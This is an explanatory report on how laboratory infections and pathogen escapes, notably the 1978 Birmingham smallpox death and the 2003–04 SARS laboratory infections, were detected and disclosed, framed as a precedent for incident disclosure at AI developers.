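# How laboratory escapes and infections were disclosed, and what that record means for incidents at AI developers

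## What is a laboratory escape, and who has to be told?

Hospitals, universities, vaccine makers and government institutes keep living pathogens in their laboratories. Occasionally one infects a member of staff, and more rarely one gets out of the building. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) drew on two decades of journals and online reports and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories had found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. After an infection or escape, somebody has to decide whether to tell the worker's family, the health authorities, the public and the World Health Organization (WHO). Some institutions disclosed what had happened quickly, while others hid an escape for years.

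Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision. A developer incident is an event at such a company, during training, testing or internal use, that harmed or could have harmed people outside it. Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026. The laboratory precedent is relevant because the institution responsible for an escape also holds the evidence, such as the freezer inventory, the accident book and the sick-leave records, just as a company holds the logs when an AI system does damage during its tests. The institution also has reasons to keep quiet. *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, from Chatham House, lists intrusive scrutiny, embarrassment and damage to reputation, which worry both laboratory managers and politicians. A company with investors and competitors has much the same worries.

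### Infection, escape and near miss

A laboratory-acquired infection is an infection caught through work in a laboratory, whether or not it spreads further. A laboratory escape is the release of a pathogen from a laboratory into the outside world, through an infected worker, air, waste or a shipment. In the largest outbreak that Blacksell and colleagues found, 109 people across 38 US states caught a common type of *Salmonella*, among them students in microbiology teaching laboratories and employees of clinical laboratories. Children who had only lived with someone who worked or studied in these laboratories also fell ill, so the outbreak was a laboratory escape as well.

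An escape need not involve a sick worker at all. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, recount the British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, in 2007. The trail led to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the world at large, but vaccine makers still used it, which made a laboratory the obvious suspect. (Blacksell and colleagues use a wider category that takes in releases confined to the building, so some of their 16 escapes may never have reached the outside world.)

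A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent a culture of a mild bird-flu virus to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, which discovered that the culture also contained H5N1, a far more dangerous strain. Both laboratories worked at high containment, and nobody caught the virus. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) uses "accident" only for events that do actual harm, and "incident" for any event that exposes staff or releases an agent, or could have done so. A near miss is therefore an incident but not an accident, and a system that records only accidents will leave it out. In Canada, where the law requires laboratories to report incidents, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 355 that exposed nobody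 from 2016 to 2022, nearly as many as the 361 confirmed exposures.

A laboratory's biosafety level is its grade of containment, from 1 to 4. A level 3 laboratory, for example, is separated from rooms with other uses. Staff enter through double doors, the air pressure inside stays below the pressure outside so that air flows inwards, and fine filters clean the exhaust. The level describes the rooms and routines, while a separate scale of risk groups, also from 1 to 4, ranks the microbes. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the appropriate level depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen's risk group. The level also reveals little about the institution. Chatham House points out that level 3 includes clinical diagnostic laboratories as well as large research centres that experiment on wild animals. There is no comprehensive international register of level 3 and level 4 laboratories, and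 published counts of level 4 laboratories range from 43 to 110.

### The chain of disclosure

If a laboratory event is reported, the worker first tells a supervisor. The institution then tells its regulator and the people who may have caught the pathogen. The government then tells the public and WHO, which can alert other states. Each step depends on the earlier ones unless somebody outside notices first.

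Workers cannot report an exposure they have not noticed. Exposure to an infectious aerosol comes without warning, and the resulting infections range from symptomless to fatal, according to *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections*. Even after a diagnosis, the cause often remains uncertain, as *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes. In early February 2004, two workers at a Beijing institute fell ill with what looked like severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the coronavirus disease that had spread around the world the year before. Infection Control Today reported that only later antibody tests showed they had probably been early cases in that year's laboratory outbreak. Other workers know that something went wrong but don't report it. Chatham House partly blames senior managers who ignore concerns about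 working practices or make staff so afraid of reprisals that they stop reporting.

Even after a supervisor learns of an accident, many laboratories only record it in a ledger or a computer file and report nothing to national authorities. Whether they must do more depends on national law. Garbuglia and colleagues believe that the known total of events is too low because many places neither require reports nor penalise failures to report. The decision about whether an event is serious enough to report also often falls to managers whom a report would embarrass.

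The people exposed need to know soonest, so that they can seek treatment, watch for symptoms or stay at home. But the institution may not know who they are. It has a list of its staff but not of the people they live with, and after a release through the air or the drains it has no record of who was exposed. Warning a neighbourhood also more or less means telling the public, so an institution that wants to avoid publicity has a motive to count fewer people as contacts.

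Governments sometimes have a good reason to delay an announcement. When SARS is not known to be spreading, a positive test is very likely to be false. The Weekly Epidemiological Record's *Case definitions for the 4 diseases requiring notification to WHO* (2009) therefore calls for an independent check by a reference laboratory, and it is hard to fault a government for waiting a few days for the result. Other reasons for delay, such as protecting a country's reputation, don't serve the public. Chatham House observes that no country would want to be on a list of disease "hotspots" linked to laboratory failures.

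The same reluctance can delay the message to WHO. In Britain, only the UK Health Security Agency may send it. Under the government's protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005*, updated in September 2025, the agency first seeks sign-off from the health ministry. The protocol allows 24 hours from confirmation of a case for the whole process, so on paper a hesitant minister has little time to delay.

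When an escape isn't reported as it should be, outsiders can still bring it to light. They might be a hospital that tests a puzzling patient, a journalist, or a laboratory that opens a parcel and finds the wrong virus in it. If nobody inside reports the escape and nobody outside notices it, there is no public record, so every list of escapes includes only those that were disclosed or discovered. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no existing catalogue is complete, in part because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting.

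### Three delays

Dividing the time between an event and its public disclosure into three intervals shows where the delays occurred. The discovery delay lasts from the event until the responsible institution learns of it. The notification delay lasts from discovery until the authorities or the people affected learn of it. The publication delay lasts from notification until the public learns of it.

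In an invented case, a technician breathes in a virus on 1 March, falls ill on 6 March and assumes she has a cold. On 11 March the institute's doctor tests her and identifies the virus. The institute informs the health ministry on 13 March and the technician's contacts on 15 March. The ministry issues a public statement on 23 March.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Infection, 1 March | Institute knows, 11 March | 10 days |
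| Notification (authorities) | Institute knows, 11 March | Ministry hears, 13 March | 2 days |
| Notification (people exposed) | Institute knows, 11 March | Contacts hear, 15 March | 4 days |
| Publication | Ministry hears, 13 March | Public hears, 23 March | 10 days |

The public learned of the infection 22 days after it happened, but the institute told the ministry two days after finding out. Reporting only the total delay would hide that. A long discovery delay may be nobody's fault, or may point to poor monitoring. A long notification delay is harder to excuse because the institution already knows. The government is usually responsible for the publication delay.

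If no one knows when the infection happened, its date must be estimated by counting back the disease's usual incubation period from the first symptoms, so the discovery delay is a range. If a newspaper breaks the story before the institution has told anyone, the publication delay is negative. If the institution never reports the infection, the notification delay has no end date, only the date when someone else found out.

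### What states must tell one another

The International Health Regulations are the treaty under which states notify WHO of certain disease events. The version in force in 1978 dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. Under the text published in the United Nations Treaty Series (*International Health Regulations*, 1971), a government had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of its health administration learning of a first case, and promptly follow up with information on the source. The rule made no exception for laboratories, so governments had to report a smallpox infection caught in one, but not a leak of smallpox virus that infected nobody. For plague and yellow fever, they had to report evidence of the microbe itself, even without a human case. WHO could investigate an outbreak only with the government's consent.

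SARS was unknown when states drew up that list, and in 2003 the treaty still did not cover it. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) acknowledged that the old Regulations had not kept up with changes in the world. The World Health Assembly's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), a resolution of 28 May, urged member states to report cases "promptly and transparently" but did not require them to. On the same day, the Assembly confirmed that WHO could check outbreaks based on unofficial as well as official sources. The laboratory infections in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing all came after that resolution and before any binding duty to report.

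The present Regulations date from 2005 and took effect in 2007. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the text with its latest changes, which have applied to most states since September 2025. The Regulations now require a state to notify WHO of every case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or human influenza of a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing it. This applies whatever the source of the infection, because the Regulations define disease as illness "irrespective of origin or source".

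The SARS case definition in the Weekly Epidemiological Record is broader for people who have worked in a laboratory with the live virus or infected specimens. A confirmed infection in one of them counts as a case even without the fever and pneumonia that the definition otherwise requires. Infection with a new influenza subtype also counts without symptoms. The smallpox definition, however, requires both the typical illness and a positive test, because a false alarm is far more likely than a return of the disease.

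A release that has infected nobody can also be notifiable, because the treaty's term "event" includes an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease. The state must notify if at least two of four criteria are met: the public health impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, or there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. In one escape listed by Garbuglia and colleagues, a vaccine plant in Belgium released wild poliovirus into the wastewater system in 2014. Under the case definitions, finding wild poliovirus in the environment will generally meet the test. The answer is less clear for less familiar pathogens, and the state that would have to report is the one that judges whether the criteria are met.

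The deadlines for national authorities start only when a report reaches them. They should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, a total of three days at most. The treaty requires states to build the capacity for immediate reporting from the local level upwards, but it places no duty on the laboratory itself. If the laboratory reports nothing, the government has nothing to assess and may therefore stay within every deadline.

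If a state stays silent, WHO can take up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state rejects WHO's offer to collaborate and the risk is grave enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said only that it "may". A government can still meet every deadline in the treaty without its own citizens hearing of the escape, because WHO passes information to governments in confidence. It may publish what a state has notified only if other information about the same event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

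## What was disclosed about the 1978 Birmingham smallpox death?

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox in the summer of 1978 and died. She worked on the floor above one of the few laboratories that still held the virus. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO was about to certify the world free of the disease.

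*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) gives the fullest account. R. A. Shooter led the inquiry, which the health secretary, David Ennals, ordered on 30 August 1978. His team praised the response to Parker's illness but was much more critical of the people who had supervised the laboratory before she fell ill.

### Parker's illness and the first announcements

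Parker felt unwell on Friday 11 August, with a headache and muscle pains, but went to work. A rash appeared on the 15th or 16th. Her doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and two days later his partner thought the rash was a reaction to the drug. On 21 August she moved to her parents' house. Their doctor sent her to East Birmingham Hospital on 24 August, and by 3 p.m. she was in an isolation cubicle.

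The hospital's doctors suspected smallpox. That evening they sent fluid from Parker's blisters to the regional smallpox laboratory, which was below her workplace. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, examined the fluid under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles characteristic of pox viruses. At ten that night Parker entered Catherine-de-Barnes, an isolation hospital in Solihull.

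Bedson had more to lose from this diagnosis than anyone, but there is no sign that he hesitated over it. He also had little chance of hiding it, because doctors outside the university already suspected smallpox, and laboratories in Liverpool and London soon isolated the virus from Parker and her mother.

The area health authority traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's close contacts. According to a later account in the Birmingham Post, it isolated her parents, the ambulance driver and 260 other people within hours, and on 28 August officials announced that 500 people were in quarantine at home. (Shooter puts the number at "over 300".) Speed mattered because the vaccine generally protects people who receive it within three days of exposure. Parker's mother, Hilda Whitcomb, was vaccinated on 24 August, three days after her daughter moved in. She still developed mild smallpox on 7 September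 and left hospital on 22 September. Nobody else caught it. Because of the publicity, British holidaymakers suddenly needed vaccination certificates to travel abroad.

Parker died on 11 September, six days after her father died of a heart attack. Bedson had taken his own life. He died on 6 September, and Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021) dates his self-injury to 1 September. He had been acutely worried about Parker's illness and the reaction of the press and public. The inquiry thought that his conflicting responsibilities for the research and its safety had probably contributed to his death.

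### The three delays

Nobody knows exactly when Parker caught the virus. Smallpox usually takes 10 to 12 days to produce symptoms, but can take from 7 to 17. Counting back from 11 August gives a date between 25 July and 4 August, and Shooter thought the last week of July was most likely.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Infection, 25 July to 4 August | Bedson's test, 24 August | 20 to 30 days |
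| Notification (health authority) | Bedson's test, 24 August | Authority begins isolating contacts | Hours |
| Notification (people exposed) | Bedson's test, 24 August | Family the same day, others by 28 August | Hours to 4 days |
| Notification (WHO) | Bedson's test, 24 August | 30 August at the latest | At most 6 days |
| Publication | Health authority hears, 24 August | Press hears, about 11 p.m. the same night | Hours |

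The last figure comes from the Birmingham Post, which says that somebody had tipped off the press by 11 p.m. The same article gets the date of Parker's admission wrong by four days, so the hour may also be unreliable. But the outbreak was certainly public by 30 August. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, a health minister told the Commons that Ennals had set up the inquiry as soon as the outbreak became known.

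The inquiry's chronology does not give the date of Britain's message to WHO, and the inquiry chose not to examine how well the authorities had kept one another informed. WHO must have known by about 30 August, because the inquiry that Ennals ordered that day included a WHO observer. It is therefore unclear whether Britain met the 24-hour limit in the 1969 Regulations.

Even a six-day delay would have been better than some governments' disclosure at the time. WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, describes an epidemic in Iran from 1970 to 1972. The government reported 31 cases, while a WHO visitor estimated 6,000 to 8,000. Iran was preparing to receive heads of state for a national anniversary, and it had seen how harshly other countries treated neighbours that admitted to cholera.

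In Birmingham most of the delay came before the diagnosis. Some of it was unavoidable because the virus was incubating, but eight or nine days passed between the rash and the test. Staff on the laboratory's own floor carried a card telling their doctors that they worked near dangerous organisms. Parker, who worked one floor up, had no card, and her doctor had no way of knowing that she worked near a smallpox laboratory. The university had decided in 1973 to offer smallpox vaccination to every department in the medical school, but had let the policy lapse. Parker's colleagues could not remember being offered it, and she was last vaccinated in 1966. If the university had told the people upstairs about the risk, her doctors might have thought of smallpox a week sooner.

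### What the laboratory had told its overseers

The government set up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group in 1975, after smallpox virus from a London laboratory killed two people in 1973. This panel of experts advised the health department on which laboratories were fit to handle the most dangerous microbes. Laboratories took part voluntarily. Bedson, an international authority on pox viruses, was a member.

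The group's inspector spent half a day in Birmingham in February 1976. He saw no smallpox work in progress, although the laboratory's day book records a considerable amount for that date. Bedson assured him that only four named people, himself included, would handle the virus. The laboratory lacked the airlock, shower and changing room that the national safety code called for, but the code left the group some discretion. The group recommended approval, relying largely on Bedson's reputation, his personal supervision and a thorough vaccination programme within his department. The health department agreed in September 1976. It asked Bedson to seek fresh clearance if the staff, facilities or work changed significantly.

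All of them changed, and Bedson did not ask. He had become head of department and had little time for the laboratory. A research student who was not one of the four took over the experiments, and she told the inquiry that he had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. Her methods also needed much more of the virus. Staff estimated that the work had tripled by March 1977. It grew perhaps tenfold after 26 May 1978, when 22 more strains arrived from St Mary's Hospital in London. Nobody told the advisory group about the transfer, although its rules required this.

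The laboratory was in a hurry because it would soon have to give up its smallpox virus. WHO wanted as few laboratories as possible to keep the virus and told Bedson in September 1977 that his would not be one of them. He proposed to finish his work by the end of 1978, and WHO accepted.

On 31 March 1978, Bedson wrote to WHO that his facilities "in no way match" its standards and that upgrading them for a few months' work made no sense. Two weeks later, before its inspectors had visited, WHO replied that the expected benefit of the research far exceeded "the minimal risk which is currently present in your laboratory".

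The inspectors came on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations". Neither the rooms nor the working practices met WHO's recommendations. The inspectors told staff to stop pipetting by mouth, to wear gloves when handling infectious material in the safety cabinet and to keep disinfectant in the sinks. They missed the practices that most alarmed Shooter. Staff drew infected fluid out of culture dishes on the open bench because the safety cabinet was too small, sometimes from as many as 90 dishes in a session. They also walked from the smallpox room into the outer laboratory in the middle of a job, wearing the same gown and gloves.

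WHO then asked Bedson to assess the risk himself. On 2 June he answered that it "must be minimal", partly because of a "progressive decline in the scale and diversity of our operations" since 1973. The 22 new strains had arrived a week earlier, and the inquiry found no support for his claim of a decline. He may have been thinking of the laboratory's earlier years, and he died before the inquiry could ask him. But he must have known about the new strains, because he had ordered them himself. His answer was misleading about how much virus the laboratory held, although WHO had been given an honest description of the rooms.

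In a reply dated 1 August, WHO passed on one inspector's view that the risks were "probably minimal". WHO also said that the laboratory should meet the standard or give up smallpox work "at the earliest possible date". Bedson was on holiday and, according to the inquiry, read the reply on 24 August. He wrote back that day that he would carry on as planned until December, and Parker's specimens reached him that evening.

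Apart from the improvements that Bedson agreed to make, nobody had acted on the inspectors' warning. WHO did not change the timetable or pass the findings to the British government. Bedson told neither the advisory group nor the health department, and he told the university only after Parker's diagnosis. The department first learned of the correspondence from a local committee that met on 28 August to look for the source of the infection. Although news of Parker's smallpox had spread within hours, it took more than 16 weeks for the government to learn that the smallpox laboratory below her workplace was substandard, and it found out only because she was ill.

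Shooter thought that WHO should have told the department in May, and suspected that it held back because the research mattered to its eradication campaign. WHO was paying for some of that research, which made it an awkward choice of inspector. Four of the inquiry's six members belonged to the advisory group whose approval they were examining, but they still concluded that the group had given the wrong advice.

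Within the university, too, almost every warning about the laboratory would have gone to Bedson. He headed the department, was responsible for safety in the smallpox laboratory, and chaired the university's committee on dangerous microbes, which had not met since February 1977. That year a member of staff dropped a tray of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and reported it to Bedson. The departmental safety officers never heard of it, and the inquiry could find no written record. The accident book covered only injuries to staff.

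In February 1966 another photographer, working in the same studio, had fallen ill with a milder form of smallpox. He was probably the first case in an outbreak that infected 73 people. Doctors mistook many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza, and by the time they recognised smallpox in April it had passed through at least four generations of patients. The laboratory had been growing the same form of the virus and had harvested a batch eight days before the photographer's first symptoms, but most people assumed that a traveller had brought the disease in. The head of the department asked two outside experts to check the laboratory's safety, and they were satisfied. Neither the university nor the city's medical officer held a formal inquiry into how the photographer had caught smallpox. When the advisory group's inspector visited ten years later, nobody mentioned the episode.

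### Why the report stayed unpublished until 1980

Shooter's team signed their report on 18 December 1978. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, had already begun to prosecute the university. Hansard's *Smallpox Birmingham* (1978) records Ennals telling the Commons on 8 December that, on legal advice, he could not publish until the case was over, for fear that publicity would prejudice the trial. He promised copies "in confidence" to the university and the unions whose members were directly affected.

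Copies of the report went out on 21 December. According to Hansard (1979), they were sent to the university, the Health and Safety Executive, WHO, the Trades Union Congress and several unions so that the recipients could deal at once with any general safety problem. One copy went to Clive Jenkins, general secretary of the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs. The covering letter, which appears in another Hansard entry (1979), said that the report could not yet be published. But it offered the copy "for your information and use" and did not mention confidentiality or ask for any undertaking.

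Jenkins gave copies to the press. A London radio station was covering the leak by 4 January, according to the archive entry for Woodley (1979), in *Smallpox outbreak*. Ten days later, Jenkins called on air for a public inquiry into laboratory safety, in LBC/IRN's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979).

"Leak" is a slightly misleading word for what Jenkins did. Hansard's *Smallpox Birmingham* (1979) records the Commons exchange of 24 January, in which Ennals insisted he had given no permission to publish. He also admitted that Jenkins had made his intention clear at a meeting on 14 December, a week before the copies went out. The union's president, the MP Doug Hoyle, said the union had told Ennals it did not want the report under a "cloak of confidentiality". Kenneth Clarke, an opposition MP, accused Ennals of deliberately getting round his own legal advice. Ennals denied it. He said the recipients needed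 the safety findings and that Jenkins, who had different legal advice, had been free to decide for himself.

The publicity complicated the prosecution. On 22 January the High Court gave the university permission to seek an order stopping the case, presumably on the ground that a fair trial was no longer possible. Newspapers had already printed the details, but the Speaker barred MPs from discussing the university's part in the affair because the case was pending.

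Despite the rule against publication, Ennals sent copies of the inquiry's findings to other laboratories. He also started a programme of inspections and promised to make the voluntary controls compulsory. A minister told the Lords on 8 February that the inspectors had already placed restriction orders on two establishments (Hansard, 1979). The public, including those who had spent two weeks in quarantine, learned of the findings about a fortnight after the copies went out, and only because Jenkins ignored the government's advice.

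The prosecution went ahead in 1979, and the magistrates dismissed the case without making their reasons public. The government still did not publish the report. In June 1980 an MP asked whether it would do so now that the university had admitted liability. The new health secretary, Patrick Jenkin, replied that he had learned the day before that no legal obstacle remained (Hansard, 1980). A union had been pursuing a claim for damages, and Parker's husband received £25,000, according to the Birmingham Post. The timing suggests that this claim delayed publication after the criminal case ended. The report appeared under a Commons order of 22 July 1980, 19 months after Ennals received it. Jenkin's foreword recorded the university's view that it was in no way at fault and that much of the report's assessment was "substantially incorrect".

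### How did the virus reach Parker?

The evidence that the virus came from the laboratory is strong. Keith Dumbell, the smallpox specialist at St Mary's, could not distinguish the virus in Parker and her mother from a strain called Abid, taken from a three-year-old patient in Pakistan in 1970. Abid was one of the strains that had arrived in May, and the laboratory was working with it in late July. There was no smallpox anywhere else in the world that Parker could have caught.

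Shooter thought the virus most likely travelled upstairs through a service duct that ran from the outer laboratory to a little-used room above. Parker went there several times a day to telephone suppliers, because the phone in her studio could not make outside calls. The panels over the duct fitted badly at both ends. When investigators released a tracer in the smallpox room with the door open, some of it reached the telephone room, though much less did when the safety cabinet's fan was running. A centrifuge in the outer laboratory also blew air towards the duct. Parker was almost the only person who used that telephone, which would explain why she fell ill and her colleagues did not.

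That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the inquiry itself observed that smallpox strikes "capriciously" among people exposed to it. The dates don't fit perfectly either. Shooter's team pointed out that Parker placed an unusually large number of orders on 25 July, when the laboratory was handling Abid, but that was 17 days before her first symptoms, at the very end of the possible incubation period. An exposure around the end of the month would fit better, and she was also using the telephone then.

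Some smallpox experts doubted that ordinary laboratory work could put enough virus into the air. The inquiry knew of no proven case of airborne infection from laboratory cultures. Its best precedent was a German hospital in 1970, where a patient on the ground floor had infected people on the two floors above, but that virus came from a coughing patient rather than a dish of cells. At the trial, experts argued that the laboratory had not produced enough virus for the duct theory to work. The Birmingham Post reports, without explanation, a calculation that it would have taken 11,812 gallons. Without the magistrates' reasons, nobody can say whether that figure persuaded them. The experts' objection was to the duct theory and did not rule out the laboratory as the source.

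The main alternative is that somebody carried the virus to Parker. One member of Bedson's department went into the outer laboratory most days, sometimes without a laboratory coat, and left without washing their hands. This person also visited Parker's studio once or twice in the last week of July to ask about a photographic technique. Regular vaccination would have protected the visitor but not Parker. Alternatively, she may have breathed in the virus in the corridor outside the laboratory, where she is thought to have run an errand that week, although many unvaccinated people used that corridor and stayed well.

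The inquiry found nothing to support the other explanations. Blood tests and interviews turned up no colleague with a mild, unnoticed case, and tests on the anatomy department's 200 primates produced no supporting evidence either. Virus left in the studio since 1966 could not have caused the 1978 case, because the 1966 outbreak involved a different form of smallpox. Shooter's team thought it likely that the 1966 photographer had caught his infection from the laboratory, but could not prove it because the methods of the time could not distinguish the outbreak strain from the laboratory's.

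Neither Parker nor Bedson could give evidence. The inquiry concluded that the duct or the visitor could have delivered a large dose of virus only if there had been an accident that the staff had not noticed or had forgotten, though repeated small releases might have been enough. The laboratory's records contain no such accident, but they did not include spills.

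## How were the SARS laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004 reported?

Between August 2003 and April 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS. The epidemic that began in 2002 had infected 8,098 people and killed 774 by the time WHO declared it contained on 5 July 2003. Lim, Ng and Tsang observed in *Laboratory Containment of SARS Virus* (2006) that laboratories were the only source of the virus after that, apart from related viruses in wild animals that spread less easily between people.

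As in Birmingham, the news came out quickly after a positive test. Health authorities in Taipei, Singapore and Beijing told WHO and the public within about two days. Most of the delay came earlier, while the workers were ill and nobody had tested them for SARS. That period lasted six days in Taipei, 13 in Singapore and about four weeks in Beijing. Two other Beijing workers had fallen ill in February 2004, but their infections did not become public until July.

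### Singapore

The Singapore patient was a 27-year-old doctoral student who wanted to compare two strains of West Nile virus. One strain required a level 3 laboratory, which his university did not have, so he worked with it at the government's Environmental Health Institute. The institute mainly studied diseases carried by mosquitoes and other insects. During the epidemic it had agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits, according to the National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003).

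DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of the COVID-19 virus, reconstructs the student's visits in its review *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The review is scathing about China, so readers should be more cautious about its judgments than its chronology. The student had 20 minutes of training before he first entered the level 3 laboratory. On his second visit, on 23 August 2003, he spent 20 minutes there alone, transferring liquid into vials. He thought the liquid contained West Nile virus, but it also contained SARS virus.

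The patient in Singapore developed a fever around midnight on 26 August. The Singapore Ministry of Health listed what followed in *The New Probable SARS Case* (2003). He saw a general practitioner on 27 August and went to the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital on 29 August, where doctors found a normal chest X-ray, diagnosed a viral fever and sent him home. He consulted a Chinese physician on 1 September. On 3 September he returned to the hospital, which admitted and isolated him. Doctors learned that he had been in a laboratory that worked on SARS, and they took specimens. The results came back positive on 8 September.

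Kim reported in *SARS Relapse in Singapore* (2003) that a ministry spokesman told the Associated Press about the case the same day and promised a press conference after a second test. That test was positive on 9 September. The ministry then published its chronology, notified WHO and announced that it had ordered 25 people into home quarantine: eight relatives, eight emergency outpatients, four discharged patients, three visitors and two practitioners of Chinese medicine. Both laboratories where the student had worked suspended research, and their staff stayed at home.

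Singapore could have justified waiting. WHO replied that the case did not meet its definition of SARS, and on 9 September it said conflicting medical analyses prevented confirmation, according to Scoop's *SARS in Singapore cannot be confirmed yet*. The ministry included WHO's objection in its statement but still treated the student as a probable case.

The announcement led other cities to take precautions against travellers from Singapore. Szep (2003) reported in *Singapore Labs Investigated in Mystery SARS Case* that Beijing's airport was keeping aircraft from Singapore away from the main terminal and checking their passengers' health separately. Shanghai took similar measures, and Taipei and Hong Kong tightened their checks. WHO had just said that travellers from Singapore "pose no risk to other countries", as quoted in the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Update On The New Probable SARS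 Case* (2003).

Early disclosure also meant publishing details that later changed. On 11 September, Balaji Sadasivan, Singapore's minister of state for health, told other governments at a WHO meeting in Manila that the student had tested positive but had not developed pneumonia, according to his *Statement By Dr Balaji Sadasivan, Minister Of State For Health, Singapore* (2003). Investigators later found evidence of pneumonia on an X-ray and a CT scan. Tests at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported Singapore's results, and by 18 September WHO counted the student as a laboratory-confirmed case, according to CDC's *SARS Coronavirus Infection in Singapore Patient* (2003).

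Singapore's Ministry of Health handed the investigation to an 11-member panel under Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert working for WHO. The ministry's *Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) lists a second WHO expert and two from CDC among the members. The other seven were local, and two of them worked at institutions whose laboratories the panel was to inspect. That was a weakness, but the four foreign experts collected the evidence themselves.

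The review panel started work on 15 September 2003. Eight days later, Singapore's Ministry of Health released the full report with a summary, *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003). Shooter's report on the 1978 Birmingham smallpox outbreak, which was initially delayed by a prosecution, had taken 19 months to appear.

*SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher* (2003) summarises the panel's strong evidence that the student was infected in the laboratory. A frozen specimen from the student's work on 23 August tested positive for both viruses. The panel had about 91% of the genome of the student's virus, and it most closely matched the only SARS strain that the laboratory used. He had not travelled to an affected area or met anyone known to have SARS, and interviews with his family and colleagues revealed no other source.

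How the SARS virus got into the West Nile sample remained unknown. The panel knew that the laboratory had live SARS virus on 21 August but could not tell whether it still did on 23 August. According to the report, whose text is reproduced in a Chinese-language blog post, *病毒、病毒泄漏和阴谋论(二)*, this was because the laboratory kept no daily record of who went in or what they did there, and had no central inventory of its virus stocks. Its manual devoted three pages to the level 3 laboratory, one of them a floor plan. Staff could work alone and had no routine health checks.

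The panel reported no sign that the student had infected anyone else. The finding was provisional, because people can carry an infection without symptoms. To rule out such infections, the panel recommended further blood tests on his colleagues from 24 September and on his household from 2 October, both after the report came out.

WHO praised the hospital for detecting the case rapidly in *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (WHO, 2003). That praise was generous, because the same hospital had sent the patient home on 29 August. He had been ill for 13 of the 16 days between his infection and the positive test, and had sought medical help on three separate days before his admission. Routine health checks at the institute might also have missed his illness, because he was a visitor.

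The panel also inspected laboratories not involved in the infection and found lesser problems at the hospital and the university, CIDRAP News reported in *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says* (2003). The National Environment Agency accepted the findings about its institute and stopped all level 3 work there. According to DRASTIC, the environment minister apologised to the public. The panel recommended a national biosafety law, which Singapore later passed.

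### Taipei

The Taipei patient was a 44-year-old army scientist at the National Defense University. He had been studying SARS since June in Taiwan's only level 4 laboratory, according to CIDRAP News' *Taiwanese SARS researcher infected* (2003). In early December he found that a bag had leaked inside a sealed transport cabinet.

The approved way to disinfect the cabinet used hydrogen peroxide vapour and took several hours. He was working alone and had to leave for a conference in Singapore. According to DRASTIC, which relies here on press reports and an interview with Della-Porta, he opened the cabinet, put his head inside, sprayed the spill with alcohol and wiped it up ten minutes later. He wore an ordinary mask and surgical gloves but no gown. (WHO's regional director, Shigeru Omi, was quoted at the time as saying that he had no gloves either.)

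The laboratory had no prompt procedure for reporting incidents. The infected worker had lost his access card and was using a borrowed one, and the laboratory's records did not show that he had been there. As with the spills in Birmingham, nobody could have discovered the accident from those records. UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS* gives 5 December as the probable day of exposure, while DRASTIC gives the 6th.

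He was in Singapore from 7 to 10 December and developed a fever on the night of his return. His father looked after him at home for the next six days. The father later said on television that his son had known early on that he might have SARS. The son had wanted to die at home because he feared that his illness would shame his laboratory and his country. He agreed to go to hospital only after his father threatened to kill himself.

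This is the clearest evidence in any of the SARS cases that fear of disgrace delayed a report. But the university also missed a chance to detect the infection when the scientist told its clinic, soon after his return, that he had influenza. The clinic had good reason to test him, because he worked with SARS virus and the early symptoms of SARS are much like those of influenza. Nobody followed up during his absence, and senior managers could not tell WHO's investigators why.

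On 16 December an ambulance took him to hospital, where an X-ray showed pneumonia and he tested positive for the virus. A second laboratory confirmed the result on the 17th, and Taiwan's health department announced the case that day.

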